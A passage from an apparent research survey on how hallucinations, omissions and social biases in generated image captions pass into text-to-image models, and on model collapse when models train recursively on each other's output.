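A classifier learns $q(t \mid x)$, the probability of each name given the picture, and can answer with the most frequent name. Suppose the captioner improves and correctly names 60 of the 100 rare birds, but still gives the rare name to 90 common ones. Each species now gets its own name more often than the other's, so a classifier could name every bird correctly. But 90 of the 150 birds given the rare name are common, so a generator asked for the rare bird would still draw the wrong one 60% of the time.

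The same thing happens with evenly spread errors. The teacher that correctly labelled 70% of images of ten kinds of animal could train a nearly perfect classifier. But 300 of the 1,000 images it labelled "cat" show other animals, so if a generator were trained on those labels, about three in ten of the images it produced for "cat" would also show another animal.

Experiments support both halves of this contrast. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained a network on handwritten digits with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. It still classified 91% of new digits correctly. Accuracy also held up when the false labels favoured particular digits, until one false label became almost as common as the true one. The network needed more correct labels as the proportion of random ones grew. To reach 90% accuracy,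 it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that with enough data, certain networks can tolerate evenly spread errors up to the point where the labels carry no information.

*Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (Na, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows that a diffusion model trained on wrong labels learns a mixture of the true classes for each label. If 40% of the images labelled "cat" are dogs, the model learns to generate a dog 40% of the time when asked for a cat. The derivation assumes that labelling errors depend only on the true class and not on the particular image.

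In a test on CIFAR-10, randomly changing 40% of the labels barely raised FID for all the images together, from 1.92 to 2.07 (lower is better). But the average of the FIDs calculated separately for each class tripled, from 10.23 to 30.45. The generator still made realistic pictures, but many of them showed the wrong class. A developer who checked only the overall FID would have missed most of the damage.

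These experiments mainly used generators that sample directly from what they have learned. Most text-to-image models add guidance, which exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the image once with the prompt, $\epsilon(t)$, and once without it, $\epsilon(\varnothing)$, and combines the two:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon(t) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big)$$

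where $s$ is the guidance scale. If this worked ideally, the model would draw images in proportion to $p(x)\,q(t \mid x)^s$. In the first bird example, the share of correct pictures for the rare name would rise from 31% at $s = 1$ to 64% at $s = 2$ and 88% at $s = 3$. Guidance helps there because the captioner uses the rare name for 40% of rare birds and only 10% of common ones. If it used the name for only 5% of rare birds, guidance would make things worse, and the correct share would fall from 5% to about 1% at $s = 3$. Real guidance only approximates this, but it should remove some scattered errors and strengthen errors that follow a pattern.

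A few scattered errors may improve the model trained on them. In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained more than 50 image generators after deliberately corrupting up to 20% of the labels or captions in the training data. In most tests, they gave an image a random class or swapped the captions of two images. Generators trained with up to 7.5% of the text corrupted made better and more varied pictures than those trained on the original text. As errors increased, performance on nearly every measure rose and then fell. Captions altered by GPT-4 gave similar results.

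Chen and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified mathematical model, in which slight errors keep the generator from sticking too closely to its training images. All their generators used guidance, which may also have limited the harm. A captioner that misnames the same bird species every time is a different case, because its errors are concentrated on one word. If the generator could no longer depict that species correctly, measures averaged over thousands of prompts would barely change.

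Attackers can also exploit the link between captions and generators. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) shows that an attacker can mislead a captioner, and *Nightshade* (2023) shows that mismatched captions can corrupt a generator.

### What omission does

Omission affects the generator differently because it does not attach a word to the wrong picture. Suppose 30 of 100 street photographs contain a stop sign and the captioner mentions it in only six of them, all correctly. If the captioner mentions one stop sign in five regardless of what it looks like, $q(t \mid x)$ is 0.2 for all 30 photographs, and this constant cancels out of the formula. The generator still learns the correct meaning of "stop sign", but has fewer examples to learn it from.

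The other 24 stop signs are in photographs whose captions don't mention them. In total, 94 captions don't mention a stop sign, so a generator asked for a street would put one in about a quarter of its pictures without being told to. The user loses some control over whether one appears.

Omissions are seldom spread so evenly. If the captioner mentions stop signs only when they are large and in the foreground, the model learns that "stop sign" means a large sign in the foreground, even though every caption is true. If the captioner never uses a name, as with the Western Kingbird, the model can't learn that name from the captions.

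### What DALL-E 3 may have inherited

Betker and colleagues trace two weaknesses of DALL-E 3 to its captioner. DALL-E 3 does not reliably follow phrases such as "to the left of", "underneath" and "behind" in prompts, and the captioner is unreliable at stating where objects are. DALL-E 3 is also unreliable at drawing particular species of plants and birds, whose names the captioner often invented or left out. One failed example in the paper used the prompt "Arum dioscoridis", the name of a plant.

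The mechanism makes both explanations plausible, but a weakness shared by a captioner and the generator trained on its captions does not prove that one caused the other. Placement is hard for image generators in general, including ones trained mostly on web text. A causal test would train the same generator twice on the same images, with only the species names corrected in one set of captions. If the generator trained on the corrected captions drew those species better and other things no differently, the captions would be the cause. Betker and colleagues report no such test. They suspect that the text encoder causes a third weakness, misspelled words in pictures, because it receives whole words as single tokens and the generator has to map them to letters.

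Zeng and colleagues found that captioning full images instead of cropped ones made little difference to their generator, so a plausible link between captions and the model trained on them can be weak.

For placement, there is at least an experiment on a different generator. In *Getting it Right*, Chatterjee, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues (2024) first counted how often captions contain words for position and size. "Left" appeared in 0.16% of the human-written COCO captions and 0.27% of the web captions they sampled from LAION. They then had LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, write new captions for about 6 million images, instructing it to describe where things are and how large they are. "Left" appeared in about a quarter of the new captions for those two datasets.

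The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 13,500 images, choosing at random between an ordinary caption and a spatial one each time. On the spatial part of T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of prompts that combine several objects and properties, its score rose from 0.151 to 0.184. That comparison mixes the effect of the captions with the effect of extra training. A further test varied the share of spatial captions:

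| Spatial captions in training | Spatial score |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.154 |
| 50% | 0.178 |
| 75% | 0.161 |
| 100% | 0.140 |

The rise from 25% to 50% is good evidence that a lack of placement words in captions contributes to poor placement in pictures. When trained on spatial captions alone, the generator scored below the original model and often failed to draw the objects in the prompt.

The choice of images also affected the score. Training only on 444 pictures with more than 18 objects each gave a score of 0.213, compared with 0.131 for 444 pictures with fewer than six. Captions can therefore explain only part of why DALL-E 3 and other models are weak at placing objects.

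The spatial captions helped even though many of them were wrong. People checked one random sentence per caption and found only about two thirds correct. An automatic check rated 83.6% of individual spatial claims correct, but it used LLaVA to judge LLaVA's own captions. The figures could also differ because a sentence can contain more than one claim. If a sentence makes two claims and each has an independent 83.6% chance of being right, the whole sentence has about a 70% chance of being correct. The generator previously had hardly any placement words to learn from, so captions that were right more often than wrong could still be an improvement.

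### Is it worse to be wrong or to leave things out?

Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024), in *Precision or Recall?*, varied the precision and recall of captions separately. Precision is the share of a caption that is true, so hallucinations lower it. Recall is the share of the image that the caption covers, so omissions lower it.

The team used about 8,000 images with human-written captions for the whole picture and for separate regions. To raise recall, they added up to three region descriptions to the main caption, which increased the average number of nouns from 12 to 35. To lower precision, they replaced some sentences with versions in which a language model had changed a few details but left most of the sentence true. They fine-tuned an open generator, PixArt-α, on each of the 20 combinations. The table gives its average score on T2I-CompBench.

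| Unaltered sentences | Main caption only | One region added | Two regions added | Three regions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.238 | 0.270 | 0.281 | 0.300 |
| 25% | 0.257 | 0.283 | 0.293 | 0.314 |
| 50% | 0.283 | 0.314 | 0.317 | 0.324 |
| 75% | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.328 | 0.336 |
| 100% | 0.320 | 0.338 | 0.341 | 0.347 |

Scores improve down every column, with the images, the generator and the amount of detail held fixed. This is the clearest demonstration here that errors in captions cause errors in pictures. Altering every sentence lowered the colour score most, from 0.344 to 0.184 with the main caption only. The score for interactions between objects fell only from 0.309 to 0.295, possibly because the benchmark measures it with CLIP, which can miss small errors.

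Cheng and colleagues conclude that precision matters more than recall, but this depends on which captions one compares. Short captions with no altered sentences scored 0.320, while captions with three extra regions scored 0.300 when every sentence was altered and 0.324 when half were. Going from no true sentences to all true sentences is also a much larger change than most developers could make to a captioner. The results more safely support the narrower finding that extra detail helps less when captions are accurate. Adding three regions raised the score by 0.062 when every sentence was altered and by 0.028 when none was.

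The errors were also artificial. A language model changed each sentence separately, so the mistakes were probably more scattered than those of a captioner that makes the same mistakes repeatedly. By the reasoning above, repeated mistakes could harm the trained model more at the same precision.

Cheng and colleagues then used three real captioners to caption 118,000 COCO images and fine-tuned two generators on each set of captions. A language model split a sample of 1,000 captions into separate claims, and LLaVA checked each claim against the image.

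| Captioner | Objects per caption | Claims judged correct | Score with Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Score with Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 4.90 | 91.1% | 0.384 | 0.365 |
| BLIP2 | 2.12 | 93.1% | 0.377 | 0.338 |
| uform | 6.52 | 83.1% | 0.371 | 0.328 |

BLIP2's captions mentioned about a third as many objects as uform's, but models trained on BLIP2's captions still did slightly better. This fits the team's conclusion, but it is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because the three captioners differ in style and vocabulary as well as accuracy. LLaVA also evaluated its own captions, as the paper acknowledges.

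A draft by Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, shows how hard it is to isolate hallucination by comparing captioners. The team captioned 400,000 images with LLaVA 1.6 and with Share-Captioner, an open captioner from the makers of ShareGPT4V. GPT-4o listed the objects in 1,000 captions from each captioner and judged three times whether each object was in the image. The team then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each set of captions and tested it on prompts about colour, position, number and features such as open eyes.

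| Training text | Words per caption | Objects not in the image | Student's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 18.78% | 36.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 118 | 16.96% | 38.8% |
| Share-Captioner | 154 | 19.67% | 41.5% |

Share-Captioner's captions had the highest hallucination rate and produced the best student, but they were also the longest, so this result doesn't show that hallucination helps. The table also doesn't support the draft's claim that even small errors have significant effects. Yu and colleagues found that generators trained on different captions drifted apart during training, but any difference between the captions could have caused this. Giving less weight to doubtful words improved the average accuracy of both students trained on generated captions. This may mean that caption errors had hurt them, but the weighting also changed the training method, which could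 itself explain the improvement.

People's captions also mention things that aren't in the picture. The original text had about the same error rate as the captioners, but it named only about two objects per caption, while they named six or seven. A generated caption therefore contained roughly three times as many false objects, along with many more true ones.

### Where captioners go wrong now

*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) has the largest recent count of captioners' errors. Annotators checked about 93,000 sentences from ten captioners against the images and marked a sentence as wrong if any part of it was false. They left out sentences they could not judge, such as ones about smells. The last column below is the error rate multiplied by the number of sentences.

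| Captioner | Wrong sentences | Sentences per caption | Wrong sentences per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.6% | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 7.8% | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| CogVLM | 8.5% | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Llama 4 | 14.8% | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 19.1% | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Share-Captioner | 26.6% | 8.8 | 2.3 |

If errors were independent, about a quarter of GPT-5's captions and more than 90% of Share-Captioner's would contain at least one wrong sentence. The small differences among the best captioners mean little. The team rechecked 539 of the annotations and found 97% correct, so a few percent of the labels are wrong. Newer captioners have appeared since, and the ten tested do not include Qwen3-VL or Gemma 4, which wrote the captions for i1 and MOSS-Image.

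Many of the captioners most often make mistakes about attributes such as colour, size or what someone is doing. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, false captions also hurt the generator most on colour. Captioners make more mistakes on illustrations and images containing text than on buildings and scenery, so a generator trained on a general collection may learn from less accurate captions for drawings than for photographs.

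Within a caption, errors are also least common in the first sentence, which usually sums up the picture, and most common in the second to fourth, which give the details. Short captions should therefore be more accurate than long ones, and a small check in *FarSLIP* (2025), which adapts CLIP to satellite images, supports this. In 200 samples, 88% of the brief captions and 80% of the long ones had no errors, and miscounting was the most common mistake. The paper reports that the errors had little effect on how well the model matched images with texts. Errors that would show up in a generator's pictures may again do less harm to a model that only has to pick the best match.

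Stronger captioners make errors that are harder to find. Saito and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score sentences for correctness and measured how often it ranked a true sentence above a false one (chance is 50%). It did so 81.5% of the time for Share-Captioner's sentences, but 64.1% for GPT-5's and 55.1% for Gemini 3 Pro's.

Many of these errors seem to occur because captioners write what usually appears in a scene instead of what is there. The team paired sentences from the captions with random images, so that the image gave almost no help in predicting the words. Llama 4 assigned higher probability to the false sentences than to the true ones. If a captioner adds a sink to every kitchen, its captions will pair the word "sink" with images of kitchens that have none.

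## How do generated captions pass on or change social biases?

A captioner can pass on a social bias in three ways. It can misname a group, for example by labeling women as men. It can describe some groups in less detail than others. Or it can mention an attribute such as gender or race only for some groups. The formula used earlier for the rare birds and the stop signs also shows how each of these affects an image generator.

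When a captioner mislabels two groups at the same rate, the smaller group's captions end up less accurate. For example, if a dataset has 700 photographs of male doctors and 300 of female doctors, and the captioner gets the gender wrong in 10% of each, 21% of the "female doctor" captions will belong to pictures of men, but only 5% of the "male doctor" captions will belong to pictures of women.

Suppose a training set shows 700 male and 300 female doctors, all wearing stethoscopes, and the captioner mentions the stethoscope for 80% of the men and 40% of the women. The words "doctor with a stethoscope" would then appear in captions for 560 men and 120 women, so a generator would draw a woman for that prompt 18% of the time instead of 30%.

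Finally, suppose the captioner writes "female doctor" for 200 of the women and "doctor" for everybody else. Of the 800 pictures captioned "doctor", 100 (12.5%) show women. A real generator would be affected less, since it treats "female doctor" and "doctor" as related texts. Every caption in these last two cases is true, so a check for false statements would find nothing wrong.

The studies below nearly all sort people into men and women by appearance, which is a simplification that most of them acknowledge.

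### More detail, more bias?

Captioning models were biased long before recaptioning became common. *Women also Snowboard* (2018) describes how they exaggerate patterns in their training data. For example, a word found in 60% of the training sentences might appear in 70% of the generated captions.

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024), in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, examined whether more detailed captions make social bias worse. They used three methods to produce more detailed versions of the short human-written captions for COCO's training images. ShareGPT4V generates a long description. FuseCap collects the output of several vision models, such as an object detector, while CapsFusion generates a short caption with BLIP. Both then use ChatGPT to merge the result with the original caption. The researchers fine-tuned a BLIP captioner separately on the original captions and on each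 of the three new sets, then used each resulting model to caption COCO's validation images.

They used these measures of bias and hallucination:

- **Gender error** is the share of captions that call a woman a man or the reverse.
- **Recall disparity** compares how often captions mention an object that is in the picture, depending on whether the picture shows a man or a woman. It is the average gap over the $m$ types of object in COCO:

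$$\text{Disparity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \left|\text{Recall}_{\text{man},j} - \text{Recall}_{\text{woman},j}\right|$$

- **LIC** measures how well a classifier can guess a person's gender from the other words in the caption, after the gendered words have gone. It compares a classifier trained on the captions in question with one trained on human captions, and a higher score means that the captions give away more than human ones do. In an example from *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (2022), which introduced LIC, the words "in a white dress holding an umbrella" scored very high for "female".
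- **CHAIR** measures hallucinated objects. CHAIR-i is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and CHAIR-s is the share of captions with at least one such object.

In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the training captions and the second for the captions the trained model wrote. All figures are on a scale of 100, and lower is better.

| Training captions | Gender error | LIC | Recall disparity | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i |
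|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (COCO) | 0 → 3.1 | 0 → 5.5 | 7.0 → 7.8 | 0 → 4.7 | 0 → 3.1 |
| ShareGPT4V | 2.5 → 3.4 | 17.4 → 14.3 | 24.9 → 30.5 | 20.7 → 21.5 | 5.7 → 6.9 |
| FuseCap | 3.2 → 4.8 | 14.3 → 17.3 | 9.9 → 16.3 | 9.2 → 13.2 | 4.0 → 6.3 |
| CapsFusion | 1.4 → 4.2 | 1.2 → 6.3 | 7.6 → 8.8 | 3.5 → 7.2 | 2.2 → 4.4 |

The more detailed sets of training captions generally showed more bias and hallucination. ShareGPT4V's captions averaged 166 tokens and mentioned 61.7% of the objects in the images, compared with 11 tokens and 42.6% for the human captions, but one in five ShareGPT4V captions named something that wasn't there. Across the four sets, LIC rose almost linearly with the share of objects mentioned ($R^2 = 0.99$) and CHAIR-s followed it more loosely ($R^2 = 0.80$), though each fit uses only four points.

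Hallucination and gender bias can overlap. One human caption describes a woman smiling while she eats dinner. FuseCap's version adds a smiling man with red hair standing nearby, who is not in the image.

The rise in LIC is harder to interpret. A long caption gives the classifier more clues, and an accurate mention of a beard or a dress raises the score just as an invented one does. LIC therefore can't separate stereotyping from accurate description, and even a careful captioner would probably score high with 166-token captions.

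Recall disparity is better evidence because it counts only objects that are in the picture. When a picture contained a handbag, ShareGPT4V's captions were much more likely to mention it if the picture showed a man than if it showed a woman, while the human captions showed almost no difference. As with the stethoscopes, a generator trained on those captions would link the word "handbag" with men more strongly than the photographs warrant.

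### Does training amplify the bias?

Hirota and colleagues report that models trained on enriched captions amplify gender bias by an average of 30.9% and hallucination by 59.5%, but their results support a weaker claim.

The 59.5% matches the average relative increase in CHAIR-i, which was 21% for ShareGPT4V, 57.5% for FuseCap and 100% for CapsFusion. CapsFusion contributes most to this average, although it hallucinated least of the three and its score rose only from 2.2 to 4.4.

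The paper does not explain how the 30.9% was calculated. The same kind of average gives 95% for gender error, 143% for LIC and 34% for recall disparity. The closest match is the 31% rise in the mean recall disparity of the three enriched sets, from 14.1 to 18.5. If the figure comes from that rise, it describes only one of the three measures of gender bias.

A bigger problem is that the model trained on human captions also scored worse than its training data. On four of the five measures, all but recall disparity, its score rose by more points than that of any model trained on enriched captions. These rises started from zero, so they cannot be expressed as percentages or included in the average.

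Human captions score zero on LIC however stereotyped they are, because LIC uses them as its baseline. They presumably score zero on gender error and CHAIR because they helped to define the right answers. Any captioner also makes some mistakes of its own on new images, whatever it learned from, so the increases in the table combine those mistakes with whatever the model picked up from its training captions.

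One measure, LIC, fell for ShareGPT4V from 17.4 in the data to 14.3 in the trained model's captions, possibly because those captions mentioned fewer of the objects (56.3% instead of 61.7%).

Comparing the four trained models with each other is more informative, since they differ only in their training captions. Gender error was 3.1% after training on human captions and modestly higher, at 3.4% to 4.8%, after training on enriched ones. Recall disparity was 7.8 with human captions but 30.5 with ShareGPT4V's, so the models clearly inherited unequal detail from their captions. The experiment doesn't establish that they amplified it more than a model trained on human captions would have. It also doesn't show what would happen to an image generator, since all four models were captioners.

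### The same images with different captions

Brack and colleagues tested image generators whose training runs differed only in the captions. Each generator made 100 pictures for each of 150 occupations, and a classifier sorted the people in them by gender. Men made up 68% of the people in the training images for these occupations. Stable Diffusion 1.1, the generator the researchers started from, drew men 52% of the time.

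| Captions in further training | Male share in the captions | Men in generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 41% | 62% |
| Long generated captions | 68% | 70% |
| Generated captions of random length | 67% | 70% |

Changing only the captions moved the share of men in the generators' output by eight percentage points. The generated captions reported the gender of the people in the images accurately, and generators trained on them produced a share of men within two points of the share in those images. The generator trained on web text differed from the images by six points.

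However, the generator was almost balanced between men and women at first, and training it on accurate captions made it draw more men, bringing it closer to the imbalance in its training photographs than web text did. Whether this is a correction depends on what the pictures should match, and the experiment did not compare them with the real workforce.

These numbers don't fit the doctor example well. Web text mentions women more than men relative to the images, so occupation names with no stated gender should have been paired with a higher share of men than the images contain. The generator trained on web text should then have drawn more than 68% men, but it drew fewer. A simpler explanation is that all three generators moved from 52% towards the 68% in the images, and the one trained on noisy web text moved less. Brack and colleagues suspect that the images matter most, but they found that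 neither the images nor the captions reliably predicted the output.

The averages also hide large gaps for individual occupations. For "psychologist", men made up less than 30% of the people in the training images and captions but about 80% of those in the generated pictures. The occupation was rare in the training data, so the generator probably relied on what it had learned earlier. Better captions can't do much to correct this when so few of the training images show the occupation.

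### Biases that recaptioning can remove from web text

Web text is also biased. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used detection software and classifiers to label the apparent gender and race of about 200 million people in a large web dataset. In images whose alt text contained any of 63 crime-related words, people labeled as men appeared 57% more often than in the full dataset, those labeled Black 51% more often and those labeled Middle Eastern 206% more often. People labeled White and people labeled East Asian each appeared 22% less often.

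Models seem to learn such links between words and gender. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" or "client", the team calculated the share of women in the images whose alt text used the word, and compared it with how strongly models linked that word with women. A linear fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation between categories for one CLIP model, depending on the test images, and about 64% for two versions of Stable Diffusion. This is a correlation, since the team did not retrain any model with different text, but it suggests that a pipeline that changes which words appear with which people will also change the model's associations.

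Captions that describe only what is visible are unlikely to call the person in a portrait a "criminal". Girrbach and colleagues used the vision-language model InternVL3 to describe each person they had detected, and its captions contained few crime-related words and were positive overall. Replacing the alt text with captions like these should therefore weaken the link between crime and particular groups.

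Generated captions wouldn't remove all social bias from the training data. In one analysis of such captions, the topics most distinctive of Middle Eastern men included firearms and the military. The captioner had presumably described what was in the pictures, and the choice of pictures was already skewed. Brack and colleagues ran into the same limit with the share of men.

*Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* reports a small test of how well three CLIP models could tell men from women in FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by gender and race. One model was trained on the best-matching web text, one on the best-matching BLIP2 captions and one on a mixture. The first two rows below are averages over the test's seven racial groups.

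| Correctly classified | Web text | BLIP2 captions | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, all groups | 89.0% | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| Women, all groups | 41.0% | 63.3% | 64.0% |
| White women | 47.1% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| Black women | 20.3% | 36.9% | 32.9% |

The model trained on web text classified most women as men. Training on generated captions cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 48 points to 12, which the paper presents as an improvement for the disadvantaged group. Most of the reduction came from the model choosing "woman" more often, which also made it worse at recognising men in every racial group. Overall accuracy still rose by two to six points, so the captions did more than shift the model's answers from "man" to "woman".

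White women's lead over Black women grew from 27 points with web text to 34 with BLIP2 captions and 42 with the mixture. Even after the improvement, the models misclassified about two thirds of Black women. The models' training images were filtered differently, so the captions may not have caused all of these changes. The result still supports reporting each group separately, because a developer who compared only men with women would have seen a large gain.

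### Where current captioners still add bias

Captioning models now rarely state the wrong gender for people in simple photographs. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six vision-language models on COCO photographs of one person, with equal numbers of men and women. The error rates for men and women differed by less than two percentage points for every model. The difference was 0.2 points for an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the model family that captioned the images for i1. These error rates count a neutral caption such as "a person on a bench" as correct, so they don't measure whether a model mentions gender more often for one group.

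The same models did much worse when they had to choose a pronoun. For example, a model was given a picture of a doctor with a patient and the words "the doctor and", and had to prefer "his" or "her" to match the doctor. MiniCPM's error rate was 45 points higher for women than for men, and Phi-3.5's was 36 points higher for men, though both had shown almost no gender gap on COCO captions. Qwen3-VL's gap was under four points. Long captions use more pronouns than short ones, so a captioner that looks unbiased on one-sentence descriptions could still get many pronouns wrong in longer ones.

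The examples in a captioner's prompt can also bias its captions. When Xiang and colleagues showed MiniCPM eight examples with women before a similar pronoun test, a gap of 27.5 points against women became a gap of 27.2 points against men. The effect was small in ordinary captioning, where Phi-3.5 made 1.9 points more errors on women after eight examples with men, and 2.1 points more on men after eight with women. Its average CLIP score was nearly the same in both cases, so a developer who relied on that score would not have noticed the difference.

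There is less evidence on skin tone. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) added skin-colour and gender labels for 28,315 people in COCO, and found that captioners did slightly better on lighter-skinned people on two of three standard measures. *LOTUS* (Hirota, Li and colleagues, 2025) used those labels to test five newer captioners. The most descriptive one, Qwen2-VL, used racial terms in 7.0% of its captions for darker-skinned people and 2.9% for lighter-skinned people. The other four used them in at most 3% of captions for either group.

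If a dataset had equal numbers of darker- and lighter-skinned people, 71% of the captions with a racial term would describe darker-skinned people. This would affect what a generator learns from those terms, but it would hardly change whom the generator draws when a prompt doesn't mention race. Most captions for both groups leave race out, and 49% of those captions would describe darker-skinned people, instead of 50%. The effect would be much larger if the captioner mentioned race often but only for some groups.

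*LOTUS* reports that more descriptive captioners show less gender bias but more skin-tone bias. Its gender result differs from the earlier finding that detail increases gender bias, but the two use different measures. *LOTUS* compares how well a model captions pictures of each group, while LIC counts clues to a person's gender. The skin-tone finding depends heavily on Qwen2-VL. Among the other four captioners, descriptiveness has practically no correlation with how unevenly they use racial terms.

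The language of the instruction can also affect a caption's accuracy. *LOTUS* compared English captions generated from instructions in English, Japanese and Chinese. For Qwen2-VL, the share of a caption's claims that the image supported differed by 7.5 points between the best and worst language, compared with 2.0 points for LLaVA-1.5. This test provides little evidence about whether captioners recognise food, dress or ceremonies from different cultures, which is probably the more important question for a worldwide image collection.

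Filtering captions could also add cultural bias. In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that the CLIP score and similar measures change with wording that leaves the content the same, such as calling the same bed an "African bed" or an "American bed". A pipeline that keeps only high-scoring captions might therefore favour some cultural descriptions over others, although the researchers did not train a model on filtered captions.

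On this evidence, recaptioning reduces bias when web text describes people in ways the picture does not support, such as by linking them to crime. It increases bias when the new captions contain guesses, or include details and labels for only some groups. If the bias lies in the choice of images, models can learn it more effectively from accurate captions than from noisy ones. Giving the captioner the alt text, the usual remedy for lost names, can preserve "Western Kingbird" but also "criminal", so a developer who wants the first without the second has to specify which kinds of words the captioner should rely on.

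## What happens when models train on each other's output again and again?

When successive models each train on the previous one's output, every generation tends to lose some of what the first model learned. *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023) named this process model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, in early collapse, and in late collapse the output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data.

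A captioner and an image generator can train on each other's output in a loop. In the main experiment on such a pair, training both models this way made the pictures much worse than training the generator alone. However, that loop contained hardly any fresh data, whereas most pipelines in practice caption real photographs.

### How rare cases vanish

Suppose one caption in a dataset of 10,000 contains the name "Western Kingbird". A model learns the frequency of every name perfectly, then writes 10,000 new captions by drawing names at random with those frequencies. The name appears once on average in the new set, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%. In that case, neither the next model trained on the new captions nor any later model in the chain can write the name.

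Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how fast this happens. If a name occurs $\lambda$ times in the original data, the chance that it has vanished after $k$ generations is approximately

$$P(\text{lost}) \approx e^{-\lambda g_k}, \qquad g_1 = 1, \quad g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}$$

| Occurrences in the original data | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 5 | Lost after 10 |
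|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 3% |

The number of kingbird captions, averaged over all cases, stays at one in every generation. In the 16% of cases where the name survives ten generations, it appears about six times on average. The data become more repetitive as fewer and fewer names fill the 10,000 captions.

Common names last much longer, because the time to lose a name grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred. Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse from random sampling alone is slow. Systematic errors can be much faster. Suppose a name starts out in 100 captions, and each new captioner uses it for only 60% of the pictures that its predecessor labelled with it. After ten generations, fewer than one caption on average would still have the name, whereas random sampling alone would almost never remove it in that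 time. A larger dataset would not help much, since the same percentage would disappear with each generation.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested repeated training on model output using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and so on. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on the real text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34, but it was 20 to 28 points higher in later generations. In one example, given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

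The team generated text with beam search, which probably made things worse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation and so passes over rare wording, much as the BLIP captioner did when it searched for the most probable caption.

Performance fell only slightly when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text. That version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real text may not account for the whole difference. But the kingbird example shows how real text can help, because a lost name would have a one in ten chance of returning in each generation.

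### Does keeping the real data prevent collapse?

Most early studies assumed that each generation's output replaces the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that new data more often accumulate alongside the old. They compared the two cases in a simple mathematical model, linear regression, with $d$ input variables, $T$ new examples per generation and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected error of generation $n$ is

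$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2}$$

By the tenth generation, the error is 10 times that of the first if data are replaced, but only 1.55 times if they accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times the original, no matter how many generations follow. Generation $i$ adds only $1/i$ of the training data available at that point, so its noise contributes to the squared error in proportion to $1/i^2$. The limit holds even though real data make up just 10% of the total by the tenth generation, and less after that.

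Small language models trained on children's stories behaved much as the theory predicts. Their error rose when generated stories replaced the earlier ones, and stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. Accumulation also means more training data, so the team tried a growing set of purely generated stories, and the error still rose, though more slowly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data in this test were machine-made too.)

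The results for images were less reassuring. The team trained a variational autoencoder, a simple type of image generator, on photographs of celebrities. Accumulating data slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. Later generations of the model still produced both male and female faces, but these no longer seemed to have glasses or accessories.

Whether real data prevent collapse depends partly on how collapse is defined. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider it avoided if the error stays below some limit, which still allows a lasting loss of performance. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating generated data can produce a worse final model than training on real data alone. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) defines collapse more loosely, as any decline in performance as generated data build up, and says that even a small share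 of generated data can cause it.

Training on another model's output can also add knowledge. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) studied language models whose developers each have some private data, collect text published by all the models, and train the next version on a mixture of old and new data. The models learned concepts missing from their own original data, but their performance on shared tasks also became more alike. Similarly, one captioner might learn bird names from another while both come to use the same phrases.

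### A captioner and a generator in one loop

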